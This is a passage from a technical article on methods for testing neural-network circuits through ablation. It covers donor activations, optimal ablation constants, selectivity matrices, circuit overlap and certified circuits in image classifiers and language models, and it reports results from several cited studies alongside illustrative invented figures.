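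Another useful comparison is a sham treatment, in which the experimenter overwrites the same neurons in the same way but uses a second photograph of a tabby as the donor, so the circuit still receives tabby evidence. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% with tabby donors and to 20% with donors of other classes, combining two photographs accounts for about 6 of the 70 points lost. If it instead falls to 30% with tabby donors, most of the damage has little to do with losing the concept. A sham could detect the problem in the earlier geometrical example from Grant and colleagues, in which activations from two images of one class combined into a point that no image of the class produced.

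However, the sham probably underestimates the damage from mixing. It introduces a mismatch in pose and position, but a second tabby's activations are still consistent with the fur and whiskers that the complement has detected, whereas a tench's would conflict with them.

The experimenter should also copy the same donors' activations into matched random sets. If tench activations lower the tabby logit and raise the tench logit as much in 40 random neurons as in the circuit, the effect isn't specific to the circuit. This control can be more demanding than zeroing random neurons because, like mean ablation, it can activate neurons that are inactive on tabbies. Since the circuit and the random sets share donors, an unusually disruptive photograph affects both equally.

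Some language-model research already uses controls like these. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining activation patching with ablation, unseen families of prompts, and control interventions that copy unrelated activations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies the activations of selected attention heads from a donor prompt into another prompt to restore a behaviour. It then runs two controls, one using a donor prompt that follows the same rule but contains different, randomly chosen words, and the other using an equal number of random heads from outside the circuit. The paper credits the circuit with the effect only if the original donor and heads do better than both controls. The donor with different words also helps identify what the heads carry, because any effect that remains can't depend on the original words.

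### Donors in studies of images

Classifier studies that use donor activations from an unrelated class are hard to find. Rajaram and colleagues tested a car circuit with banana activations, but they used no other donor class. A single search of preprints from June 2025 onwards found no newer example, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied three vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They chose donors at random from examples of the same task with a different answer. For a question about a picture with three bananas, the donor might be a picture with five. They copied the donor's activations into everything outside the circuit, which tested whether the circuit was sufficient for the task.

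Their score shows how inserted evidence can affect a measurement. It takes the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the *donor's* answer, then rescales this difference so that 1 is the intact model's value and 0 is the value when every component carries the donor's activations. With every component replaced, the model has in effect processed the donor's prompt and should favour the donor's answer. A score of 0 therefore indicates a worse failure than having no information about the answer. By this measure, circuits for the visual tasks needed 15% of the models' components on average to score above 0.8, compared with 7% for equivalent tasks in text.

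### Unrelated donors and closer contrasts

A tench photograph differs from a tabby photograph in almost every respect, including the background. If replacing the circuit's activations with those from a tench photograph lowers the tabby logit, the circuit may have been carrying evidence of stripes, fur, or the sofa that tabbies often lie on. Using a replacement photograph that shares more with the original leaves fewer possible explanations.

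Suppose the circuit's 4 points of tabby evidence consist of 1 for fur, 2 for a cat's face and 1 for stripes. A tench donor supplies none of these, so the tabby logit falls by 4. An Egyptian cat donor supplies the fur and the face, so the logit falls by only 1. Both results are correct, but the first measures everything in the circuit that distinguishes a tabby from a fish, while the second measures only what distinguishes a tabby from a similar cat.

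Replacing the circuit's activations with those from an unrelated class tests whether the network needs the circuit to recognise tabbies. Showing that the circuit represents "tabby" and not just "cat" also requires a donor from a similar class, such as Egyptian cat. If the logit barely changes with an Egyptian cat donor, the circuit might still be essential, because the donor supplies mostly equivalent evidence.

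In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) looked for neurons that detect circles in handwritten digits by contrasting similar images. The clean image was an 8 and the corrupted image was a 3, which has a similar shape but no closed loops. A second pair was a 6 and a 5. Nainani ran the network on the 3, copied in the activations from the 8 one neuron at a time, and measured how close all the logits came to those for the 8. The neurons in each layer that brought the logits closest formed the circuit.

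This restores the concept instead of removing it, so it is the reverse of donor ablation. Nainani notes that copying in the other direction, as donor ablation does, tends to miss important neurons when a network has redundant ones, which is the same problem as with OR gates.

Even a pair as close as 8 and 3 doesn't isolate the concept of a circle, because the digits have different labels and an 8 has ink on its left side where a 3 has none. A neuron that responds to that ink would bring the logits closer to those for an 8 without detecting circles. Testing the pair 6 and 5 as well gives some protection against this mistake, but only if the same neurons prove important for both pairs and also respond to 0 and 9.

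### Photographs with the object painted out

For natural photographs, the closest donor is the same picture without the object. Żukowska and colleagues used such pictures in a method called Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). The pictures came from ForAug, a dataset made by cutting the object out of ImageNet photographs and using an image model to fill the hole with plausible background. For each class they used 128 photographs that the intact network classified correctly.

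These donors greatly reduce the problem of inserted evidence, because the edited picture contains no competing object such as a tench or banana. In the worked example, such a donor might contribute close to 0 to both classes, as zeroing does, while keeping the neurons at values that a plausible picture produces. Background generated by the image model could still add some evidence.

Vi-CD searches for circuits made of connections between attention heads and other blocks in vision transformers. It goes through the connections one at a time, replacing what each carries for the original picture with what it carries for the edited one, and keeps the replacement if the target class's logit hardly changes. Connections that carry only background information transmit the same signal for both pictures, so they tend to drop out of the circuit. This helps if the researcher wants a circuit for the object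 itself, but the researcher then can't use the circuit to tell whether the network relies on the background.

To evaluate a circuit, the researchers ran the network on the original photograph but replaced the signals in every connection outside the circuit with those from the edited picture. This tested whether the circuit could recognise the object on its own, with the original background still available throughout the network.

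On ViT-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet, Vi-CD's circuits classified their target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the connections. They were about ten times sparser than circuits of similar accuracy from the best of the faster methods tested. Vi-CD also achieved high accuracy with very few connections in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The background, which stays in place, can't explain the result on its own, because randomly chosen connections did far worse with the same background.

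That is strong evidence that the circuits are sufficient. It doesn't show whether ablating a circuit removes the concept, because the main test doesn't replace the circuit's activations with those from the edited picture while leaving the rest of the network intact. The rest of the network has more than 90% of the connections, so it could easily contain another route to the same answer.

### Vi-CD's random circuits

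The researchers did interfere with the circuits in a different experiment called steering. They calculated the direction in which activations differ between images with and without some content, then subtracted part of each activation along this direction. Unlike donor ablation, steering keeps the rest of the activation and adds nothing from another image.

One experiment used circuits for assault rifles, revolvers and rifles. The model had to match harmless pictures with captions, some of which contained an inserted word for something dangerous. Without steering, it ranked such a caption among its best matches for 11.68% of the pictures. Steering removed 40% of the danger-related part of the activations, either in a weapon circuit or in equally many random connections, with three runs of each:

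| Circuit | Error with the circuit steered | Error with random connections steered |
|---|---|---|
| Assault rifle | 5.15% | 9.09% |
| Revolver | 5.69% | 9.23% |
| Rifle | 4.86% | 8.79% |

The circuits clearly did better, but the random connections produced about two fifths of the improvement on average. Without this comparison, a reader might have credited the circuits with all of it. Żukowska and colleagues conclude that steering any set of connections has some general suppressing effect.

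The contrast was sharper in the experiment on pasted words. For large words, steering the circuit reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Steering random connections reduced accuracy about as much but suppressed the attacks much less. When the researchers drew the random connections only from outside the circuit, strong steering up to the middle layers made the attacks more successful. As with random neurons, the comparison depends on whether the random sets can include parts of the circuit.

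### Repeated runs find different circuits

The researchers also ran Vi-CD 20 times for each class, with a different sample of 128 photographs each time. When they compared two circuits for the same class, typically 60% to 80% of the connections in at least one of the two circuits were in both. If each circuit had 100 connections, they would share between 75 and 89. About a third of the connections (34.5%) formed a stable core that appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class.

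Żukowska and colleagues interpret the differences as genuine redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. If so, a donor ablation of one circuit might leave another partly working. But the overlap also grew steadily as they increased the sample from 8 photographs to 128, which suggests that some of the variation is noise from small samples. They also note that small differences in which of several similar connections the search keeps can build up as it continues. An overlap of 0.6 to 0.8 is consistent with any of these explanations. Ablating circuits from different runs, singly and together, would provide better evidence.

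The circuits for the two corgi breeds, Pembroke and Cardigan, shared many more connections with each other than with the circuits for revolvers or tenches. Replacing the Pembroke circuit's activations with those from a Cardigan would therefore presumably leave much of what the circuit carries unchanged, as happens when activations from an Egyptian cat replace those in the tabby circuit.

### How much the replacement value changes the result

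The most detailed evidence on replacement values comes from language models. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested a GPT-2 circuit for the sentence task with Mary and John. In the original study, researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with mean activations, and the circuit recovered 87% of the logit gap between the right and wrong names. Under other reasonable choices of method, scores went above 100% or below 0%.

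Replacing the means with activations from another sentence lowered the score, although the difference wasn't statistically significant when individual connections were ablated instead of whole components. Calculating the means over more sentences raised the score, as did calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages, instead of averaging the logit gaps first. Even with a fixed method, the circuit matched the model well on average but not on many individual sentences.

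A tiny transformer, compiled from known code rather than trained, shows why the disagreement between zero ablation and donor ablation can't simply be a matter of error. The network computes the proportion of letters so far that are x's. One of its connections carries only each letter's position, which is the same for every input of the task. Donor ablation replaces the connection's activation with its activation on another input, so nothing changes. Zero ablation removes the position information and breaks the network. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under donor ablation.

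Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the correct circuit and concluded that three discovery methods, all based on donor activations, didn't fully recover that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and counted a connection as part of the circuit only if it matters under donor ablation. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly.

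An image classifier may contain neurons whose activations are the same for every image. Suppose one always has an activation of 6, and later layers rely on it. Setting it to zero might ruin tabby recognition along with everything else, but replacing its activation with one from a donor image of any class would leave it at 6. Neurons like this are one possible reason a classifier stops recognizing tabbies when a circuit is zeroed but still recognizes them when the circuit's activations come from a donor. A constant activation isn't evidence about tabbies, so using a donor is the more useful test here.

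### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose a replacement value that avoids misleading the network as far as possible. Their *optimal ablation* sets a component to the constant *a*\* that makes the ablated model's outputs as close as possible to the intact model's:

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(output with the component set to *a*, intact output)

Here *L* is a loss that measures how much two outputs differ, and the average is taken over a chosen dataset. In practice they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

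No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. Such a replacement is drawn from some collection of values, and the average damage over that collection can't be lower than the damage from the best single value. The constant carries no information about the particular input, so any damage beyond this minimum must come from spoofing.

They measured the damage for 156 components of GPT-2 on the Mary and John task. The table shows the damage from the best constant as a share of the damage from each other replacement, for the median component:

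| Replacement value | Best constant's share of the damage |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Activation from a random sentence in the task | 17.7% |
| Mean over the task | 33.0% |
| Activation from the same sentence with other names | 88.9% |

Replacing activations with zeros did about nine times as much damage as replacing them with the best constant. Real activations from a random sentence did less damage than zeros, but still more than five times as much as the best constant. The mean, which may not occur on any sentence, did about three times as much as the best constant. For the median component, then, over four fifths of the damage from a random sentence's activations came from giving the model misleading values.

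The closely matched donor came nearest to the minimum, partly because this ablation is only partial and deletes less information, which makes the comparison slightly unfair. These figures come from a language task in which the random donors still had the same general form as the originals. It is unknown whether tench activations would mislead an image classifier more or less than this.

Optimal ablation can mislead when the constant is chosen using only examples of the target concept. If the dataset contained only tabby photographs, the best constant would probably be close to a typical tabby activation. The ablated circuit would then indicate a tabby in every picture, and tabby accuracy would hardly fall. A mean over tabby photographs has the same problem. The dataset has to include many other classes so that the constant can't be right by always giving the same answer.

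Li and Janson admit that some components may have no neutral value, and that an optimised constant might activate mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task. They also discuss training networks with dropout, which zeroes random neurons so that later layers learn to treat a zero as missing information. Zero ablation would then measure lost information more accurately, but they expect such a network to spread its computations over more components, making its circuits harder to find.

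Later work treats the replacement value as part of the claim about a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that different replacement values can produce different circuits from the same model and task. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) always evaluates a circuit under a stated "patching setting", which specifies what the experimenter replaces and where the new values come from. For a tabby circuit, the setting would have to name the donor classes, since a result obtained with activations from tench images may not hold with activations from Egyptian cat images.

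## Whether the damage is confined to the target concept

The random-neuron and corrupted-input controls don't show whether an ablation also damages other concepts. A circuit can pass both because the network uses it to recognise everything. For example, ablating the edge detectors in an early layer would ruin tabby recognition, and few random sets of neurons would do as much harm, but it would also stop the network from recognising teapots.

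Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, found both general and specialised neurons in a small network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, which classified 94.6% of handwritten digits correctly. Removing neuron 12 from the first layer lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points, more than removing any other single neuron. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points each on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, and by about 30 on 6 and 8. Testing only fours could have made neuron 12 look like a detector of fours. Removing neuron 19 lowered overall accuracy by only 11.6 points, and the loss was much heavier on the digit 1 than on any other.

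### Selectivity

The simplest remedy is to measure both falls in accuracy and subtract, as in the score that Fereidouni and colleagues use:

selectivity = fall on the target classes − fall on the other classes

Random ablation can also hurt the target more than the other classes, so the experimenter calculates the same quantity for matched random sets and subtracts their average:

adjusted selectivity = selectivity of the circuit − average selectivity of the random sets

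Suppose ablating random sets of neurons lowers tabby accuracy by 6 points on average and accuracy on other classes by 4, a selectivity of 2. Ablating the circuit from the earlier example lowers tabby accuracy by 70 points and the other classes by 5, so its selectivity is 65, or 63 after subtracting the random sets' 2. Ablating a second circuit lowers tabby accuracy by 70 points and the other classes by 65, so its selectivity is 5, or 3 after the same subtraction. A random-neuron test that uses only tabby photographs can't tell these circuits apart, because it compares a 70-point drop with a 6-point drop in both cases.

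The adjustment matters most when the target is a fragile class. If a network barely separates tabbies from Egyptian cats, any disturbance might lower accuracy by 25 points on tabbies and 5 on the average class. Random sets would then have a selectivity of 20. A circuit that causes drops of 30 and 8 has a selectivity of 22, but only 2 after subtracting the selectivity of the random sets.

Selectivity can mislead in several ways. A class that starts at 30% accuracy can lose at most 30 points, so falls are easier to compare as shares of each class's accuracy before ablation. If an ablation destroys accuracy on every class, the target's fall and the average fall elsewhere will be similar whatever the circuit does, though a smaller ablation might have separated them. The average also doesn't show how the damage is spread. A mean fall of 5 points over 999 other classes might mean that every class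 lost 5 points, or that about 50 classes lost all their accuracy and the rest were untouched.

### Circuits found from another class's images

Random sets match a circuit in size, but they weren't chosen by a discovery method, which selects neurons with large effects. Some neurons have large effects whatever the picture shows. A fairer comparison for a tabby circuit is to run the same method with the same settings on photographs of teapots, ablate the resulting circuit, and test the network on tabbies. If this harms tabby recognition as much as ablating the tabby circuit does, the method has found neurons the network needs in general.

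Repeating this for several classes gives a matrix, with a row for each ablated circuit and a column for each class tested. These invented figures show falls in accuracy, in points:

| Ablated | Tabby | Egyptian cat | Tench | Teapot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby circuit | 70 | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Egyptian cat circuit | 35 | 72 | 5 | 4 |
| Tench circuit | 5 | 3 | 68 | 5 |
| Teapot circuit | 4 | 6 | 3 | 75 |
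| Random sets (average) | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Selective removal produces large falls on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere. Ablating a circuit that everything depends on would produce large falls all along its row, so comparing cells within a row controls for the circuit's general harmfulness. Comparing cells within a column controls for the fragility of the class, since a fragile class would have large falls all the way down its column.

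Comparing two classes cancels both the circuit's general harmfulness and the class's fragility. For tabby and tench, the sum of the diagonal falls minus the sum of the other two is (70 + 68) − (4 + 5) = 129. If every fall were just the sum of those two effects, the result would be zero.

The column also gives a p-value. If the experimenter has circuits for 99 unrelated classes, and ablating the tabby circuit hurts performance on tabby images more than ablating any of the other circuits, the earlier formula gives *p* = 1/100. This only works if the circuits are about the same size, since larger ones tend to do more damage.

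### Six tasks in five language models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built such a matrix for language models, with tasks in place of classes. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, the sentence task with Mary and John, a multiple-choice question about object colours, and the easy and hard halves of a set of science exam questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B.

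They looked for circuits at two scales. At the coarse scale, the units were components, meaning attention heads and MLP blocks (whole layers of neurons), and each model had between 234 and 1,188 of them. At the fine scale, the units were the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks, and each model had at least 229,376.

The procedure was the same at both scales:

1. Score every unit on each of 1,000 examples of a task, and keep the top 10% for each example.
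2. Put a unit in the task's circuit if it made the top 10% in at least half of the examples.
3. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.
4. Do the same with a random set of equal size, drawn from outside the circuit and containing the same mix of heads and blocks.
5. Ablate the circuits of the other five tasks and measure accuracy on this one.

They scored units with two fast estimates of the effect of activation patching, EAP-IG and RelP. Both multiply the difference in a unit's activation between the original prompt and a slightly altered one by an estimate of how strongly the output responds to that unit. EAP-IG averages this response over several points between the two prompts, and RelP calculates it with modified rules.

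Li and Subramani define the *necessity* of a circuit as the extra accuracy lost when they ablate it instead of the random set, divided by the intact accuracy. Their *specificity gap* is a column comparison:

specificity gap for task A = fall on A from ablating A's circuit − average fall on A from ablating the other tasks' circuits

The table gives averages over models and tasks, with the gap in points of accuracy:

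| Circuits | Necessity, zero ablation | Necessity, mean ablation | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The top row is the second invented circuit come to life. Ablating an EAP-IG component circuit cost the models far more accuracy than ablating matched random components, by 56% of the intact accuracy. But ablating another task's circuit did almost exactly as much harm. Anyone who had run only the random control would have reported successful circuits for most of the tasks. (The logic task was the main exception, because ablating its circuit did little more harm than ablating random components.)

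Ablating neuron circuits confined the damage much better, though it still affected other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neuron circuit removed all of the accuracy on addition and 55–72% on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's circuit removed 26–31%. The logic and sentence tasks showed no gap between the two kinds of ablation in this model. The model's accuracy on the logic task was about 51%, close to chance with two possible answers, so there was hardly any accuracy to remove.

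Li and Subramani compared the accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation over 180 combinations of model, circuit and task, and found that they agreed closely. The correlation was 0.97 for component circuits from either scoring method, and 0.86 (EAP-IG) and 0.80 (RelP) for neuron circuits. The lack of specificity therefore probably doesn't come from zero being an unusual activation value. They didn't try substituting activations from individual prompts.

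Donor activations may matter when the tasks are very similar. Bayat Makou and colleagues derived copying circuits from words of different frequency and tested whether each circuit works better on the kind of words it came from. The advantage was significant in every model with individual donors and in none with mean ablation. With zero ablation it was at most 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger models' circuits barely worked under zero ablation, which left little room for a difference, but that can't explain the result for mean ablation. These experiments tested whether the circuit is sufficient, so they don't contradict Li and Subramani. They suggest, though, that a matrix for closely related concepts, such as tabby and Egyptian cat, should include more than one replacement value.

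### Overlap between circuits

The component circuits weren't specific to their tasks because they were largely the same. On average, the EAP-IG component circuits for two tasks shared 56% of their combined components, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the *same* task shared only 23%. So the choice of scoring method affected a circuit's contents more than the choice of task did. This is a good reason to use circuits from unrelated classes as controls, since they reflect whatever biases the discovery method has.

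Li and Subramani also split pairs of circuits into a shared part and a part exclusive to each task, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Ablating the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive part usually hurt other tasks as much as its own, but ablating the part exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of these heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text.

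Another check, which takes less compute, is to measure neuron overlap without ablating anything. In *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) select neurons in a language model whose activations vary most over the examples it should forget, then train small modules to suppress those neurons when the topic comes up. To see whether the neurons were specific to the topic, they repeated the selection on 40 examples the model should keep and counted how many of the same neurons were selected. The overlap was 27% in Llama 3.1, 38% in DeepSeek, 46% in Phi 3 and 59% in Qwen2.5.

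Prenkaj and colleagues describe the shared neurons as a minority, which is wrong for Qwen. The selection took the top 5% of neurons in each layer, so two unrelated selections would overlap by only about 5%. The overlap is far higher in all four models, so a good part of the selection must reflect neurons that vary a lot on any text. Suppressing random neurons with the same modules had almost no effect in any of the models. Here too, the selected neurons can have a larger effect than random ones even if the selection would have been much the same without the target examples.

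The overlap percentage needs an upper reference point as well as a lower one, and the overlap between two different samples of forget examples can provide it. If those samples share only 60% of their selected neurons, a 59% overlap with the other examples means that using forget examples made almost no difference to which neurons were selected. If they share 95%, the same 59% leaves a substantial share of neurons specific to the forget examples. Overlap also gives every neuron equal weight, although one shared neuron may have more effect than all the others. The suppression modules respond to the input, so they could suppress general neurons only when the topic comes up, which a permanent ablation cannot do.

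Circuits in image classifiers overlap too. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories from AlexNet, an early convolutional network. For each category, they removed the connections that contributed least to its score until accuracy began to fall. The resulting circuits kept about 91% of the network's accuracy on average. Most pairs of circuits were highly similar, though some were clearly separate.

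Some of that similarity is expected by chance. The circuits kept 55% of the connections on average, and two random sets of that size would share about 38% of their combined connections. Andrade and Konkle didn't ablate the circuits, so we don't know how much damage this would do to other categories. With circuits this large, though, it would be surprising if the damage were small.

### Classes that ought to share neurons

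Some overlap is legitimate. A network that has learned to recognize a cat's face doesn't need to learn it again for each breed, so the 40-point fall for Egyptian cats in the invented matrix isn't a mistake by the discovery method. Vi-CD's circuits for the two corgi breeds showed the expected overlap. Nearly all pairs of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had almost no overlap, except the pair for the two halves of the science exam.

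Whether the damage to Egyptian cats matters depends on the claim. It is compatible with the claim that these neurons take part in recognising tabbies, since breeds can share neurons. But it counts against the claim that the ablation removed "tabby", because a network that had never seen a tabby could still recognise an Egyptian cat. If the ablation had removed "cat" instead, every breed should fail about equally, but the matrix shows that some breeds fail more than others.

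It helps to report related and unrelated classes separately. A single average would mix the 40 points for Egyptian cats with the 4 and 6 for tench and teapots, and the result would depend on how many cats are in the dataset. ImageNet has far more dog breeds than cat breeds, so a terrier circuit would look less selective than a tabby circuit even if both were equally well separated from non-pet classes.

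Any two tasks will share the components that the model needs for every task, so overlap between two classes has to be checked against a third. Li and Subramani point to earlier studies that took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In one, 78% of the attention heads in a circuit for the sentence task also appeared in a circuit for a task about coloured objects, but that overlap could include heads the model needs for every task. With image classes, if ablating the neurons common to tabbies and Egyptian cats doesn't affect teapots, those neurons probably have something to do with cats.

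### Classes that improve

In the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7. Removing neurons 5 and 10 together raised it by 5.2 points, more than the 3.1 and 0.5 from removing them separately. Ablating groups of similar filters in VGG19, a much larger convolutional network, also improved accuracy on some ImageNet classes. They suggest that training involves compromises, and that a network may learn to misclassify a few examples of one digit in order to classify many more of another correctly.

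*What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar effect in an audio model. Ablating 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz raised accuracy on country and pop, perhaps because the network had been relying too heavily on those neurons and mislabelling other genres.

A rise in accuracy on other classes increases selectivity. This seemed reasonable in CatFish, where the network gave fewer false alarms, but a damaged network can produce the same result by answering "5" whenever it is unsure. Its accuracy on fives rises because the sevens it now also calls "5" don't count against that score. Per-class accuracy can't distinguish this from a real improvement, so the experimenter has to check how often the network gives each label wrongly, or use a corrected score. Andrade and Konkle, for instance, subtract the rate at which the network predicts a category that isn't in the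 picture.

### Concepts and the cues that accompany them

Even if ablating each circuit lowers accuracy only on its own concept, the circuit may detect something that often appears with the concept. If most of the tabbies in the example photographs lie on sofas, the discovery method may pick neurons that detect sofas, and ablating them will lower accuracy on photographs of tabbies on sofas. The test images usually come from the same collection as the examples, so sofas are common in them too.

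A matrix will sometimes expose this, because ImageNet has a class for studio couches and their recognition would suffer. But it has no class for wrists, and a wrist is a useful cue for a watch. No column of the matrix would show that a "watch" circuit was partly a wrist circuit. The direct test is to break the association, as in these invented accuracies:

| Test photographs | Intact network | After ablating a true tabby circuit | After ablating a sofa circuit |
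|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby on a sofa | 90% | 20% | 35% |
| Tabby on grass | 88% | 18% | 86% |
| Sofa, no cat | 85% | 84% | 30% |

Both circuits would look like tabby circuits if we read only the top row. Vi-CD addresses this problem during circuit discovery by using donor images that keep the background but remove the object.

Li and Subramani repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with learned features instead of neurons. For the sentence task, ablating the 256 features shared by at least half the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each example's *own* most important features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which means dividing its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, and that the features that pick out the name differ from one example to the next. Averaging over examples had therefore kept the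 template features and discarded the ones that identify the name.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to filter out accidental cues by checking which neurons stay in the circuit when the example images change. Their method works with any discovery algorithm. For image classifiers it goes as follows:

1. Start with 50 photographs of a class.
2. Delete each one with probability 0.6, which leaves about 20.
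3. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining photographs and note which neurons it selects.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a thousand times, counting each run as one vote for or against every neuron.
5. Include a neuron if the votes show with high confidence that the algorithm selects it more than 95% of the time, and exclude it if the algorithm rejects it that often. Otherwise *abstain*, which in practice also leaves the neuron out.

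The method comes with a guarantee about the *edit distance* between two sets of photographs, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. Let *p* be the probability of deleting a photograph and *τ* the required share of votes. Certified decisions hold for any set within distance

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down.

Swapping one photograph makes no difference in the 60% of runs that delete it, so at most 40% of the votes can change. A neuron with more than 95% of the votes therefore keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. With two swaps, only 36% of runs delete both photographs, so up to 64% of the votes could change and the majority is no longer guaranteed. This is why the formula gives *r* = 1.

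Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged within this distance. Their proof shows only that each certified neuron keeps its majority, which is slightly weaker. A neuron that dropped from 96% to 56% of the votes would keep its majority, but a new run of the method would abstain from it.

They tested the circuits on ResNet-101 by zeroing every neuron outside the circuit and measuring accuracy on photographs of the circuit's own class. The circuits came from ordinary ImageNet photographs, and four of the five test sets differed from these in some way. The table compares them with circuits from the same algorithm without certification, each at its best size:

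| Test set | Whole network | Uncertified circuit | Certified circuit | Neurons kept, uncertified | Neurons kept, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20% | 73% | 93% | 40% | 27% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| ImageNet-C (blurred photographs) | 57% | 72% | 92% | 70% | 42% |
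| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81% | 93% | 98% | 70% | 42% |

For the class "digital watch", the neurons the method kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it abstained from responded to hands and wrists. Circuits that included every neuron with a simple majority of votes were clearly worse, so the strict threshold helps beyond the effect of averaging. The advantage was much smaller with other ways of scoring neurons, and in a vision transformer the two kinds of circuit differed by at most about two points.

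The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because each circuit is tested only on pictures of its own class. A network that labelled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A third of a network scores 94% on photographs where the whole network scores 7%, which is suspicious. Zeroing the neurons that other classes rely on makes the network less likely to predict those classes, and the false-alarm correction of Andrade and Konkle would show how much of the gain comes from that. The ImageNet-O result is even stranger, since by the paper's own description the pictures show objects for which the network has no label. If the 98% is the rate at which circuits give these pictures their own class's label, it is an error rate.

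Stability doesn't guarantee that a circuit represents the concept either. If every photograph of a watch includes a wrist, wrist neurons can be selected in every vote. If 30 of 50 tabby photographs include sofas, replacing them takes 30 edits, but the guarantee covers only one. More photographs make larger guarantees possible. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues extended the guarantee to an edit distance of 59, and their circuits still outperformed the uncertified ones.

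These are all tests of sufficiency and stability. Anani and colleagues didn't ablate the certified circuits to see whether the rest of the network could still recognise the class, and the strict threshold might well make such an ablation less effective. A neuron that recognises tabbies from behind matters in only a few photographs, so the vote could easily leave it out, and it would keep working after the ablation. This effect can be large in language models. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 85% of the examples' circuits instead of 50%, necessity fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19.
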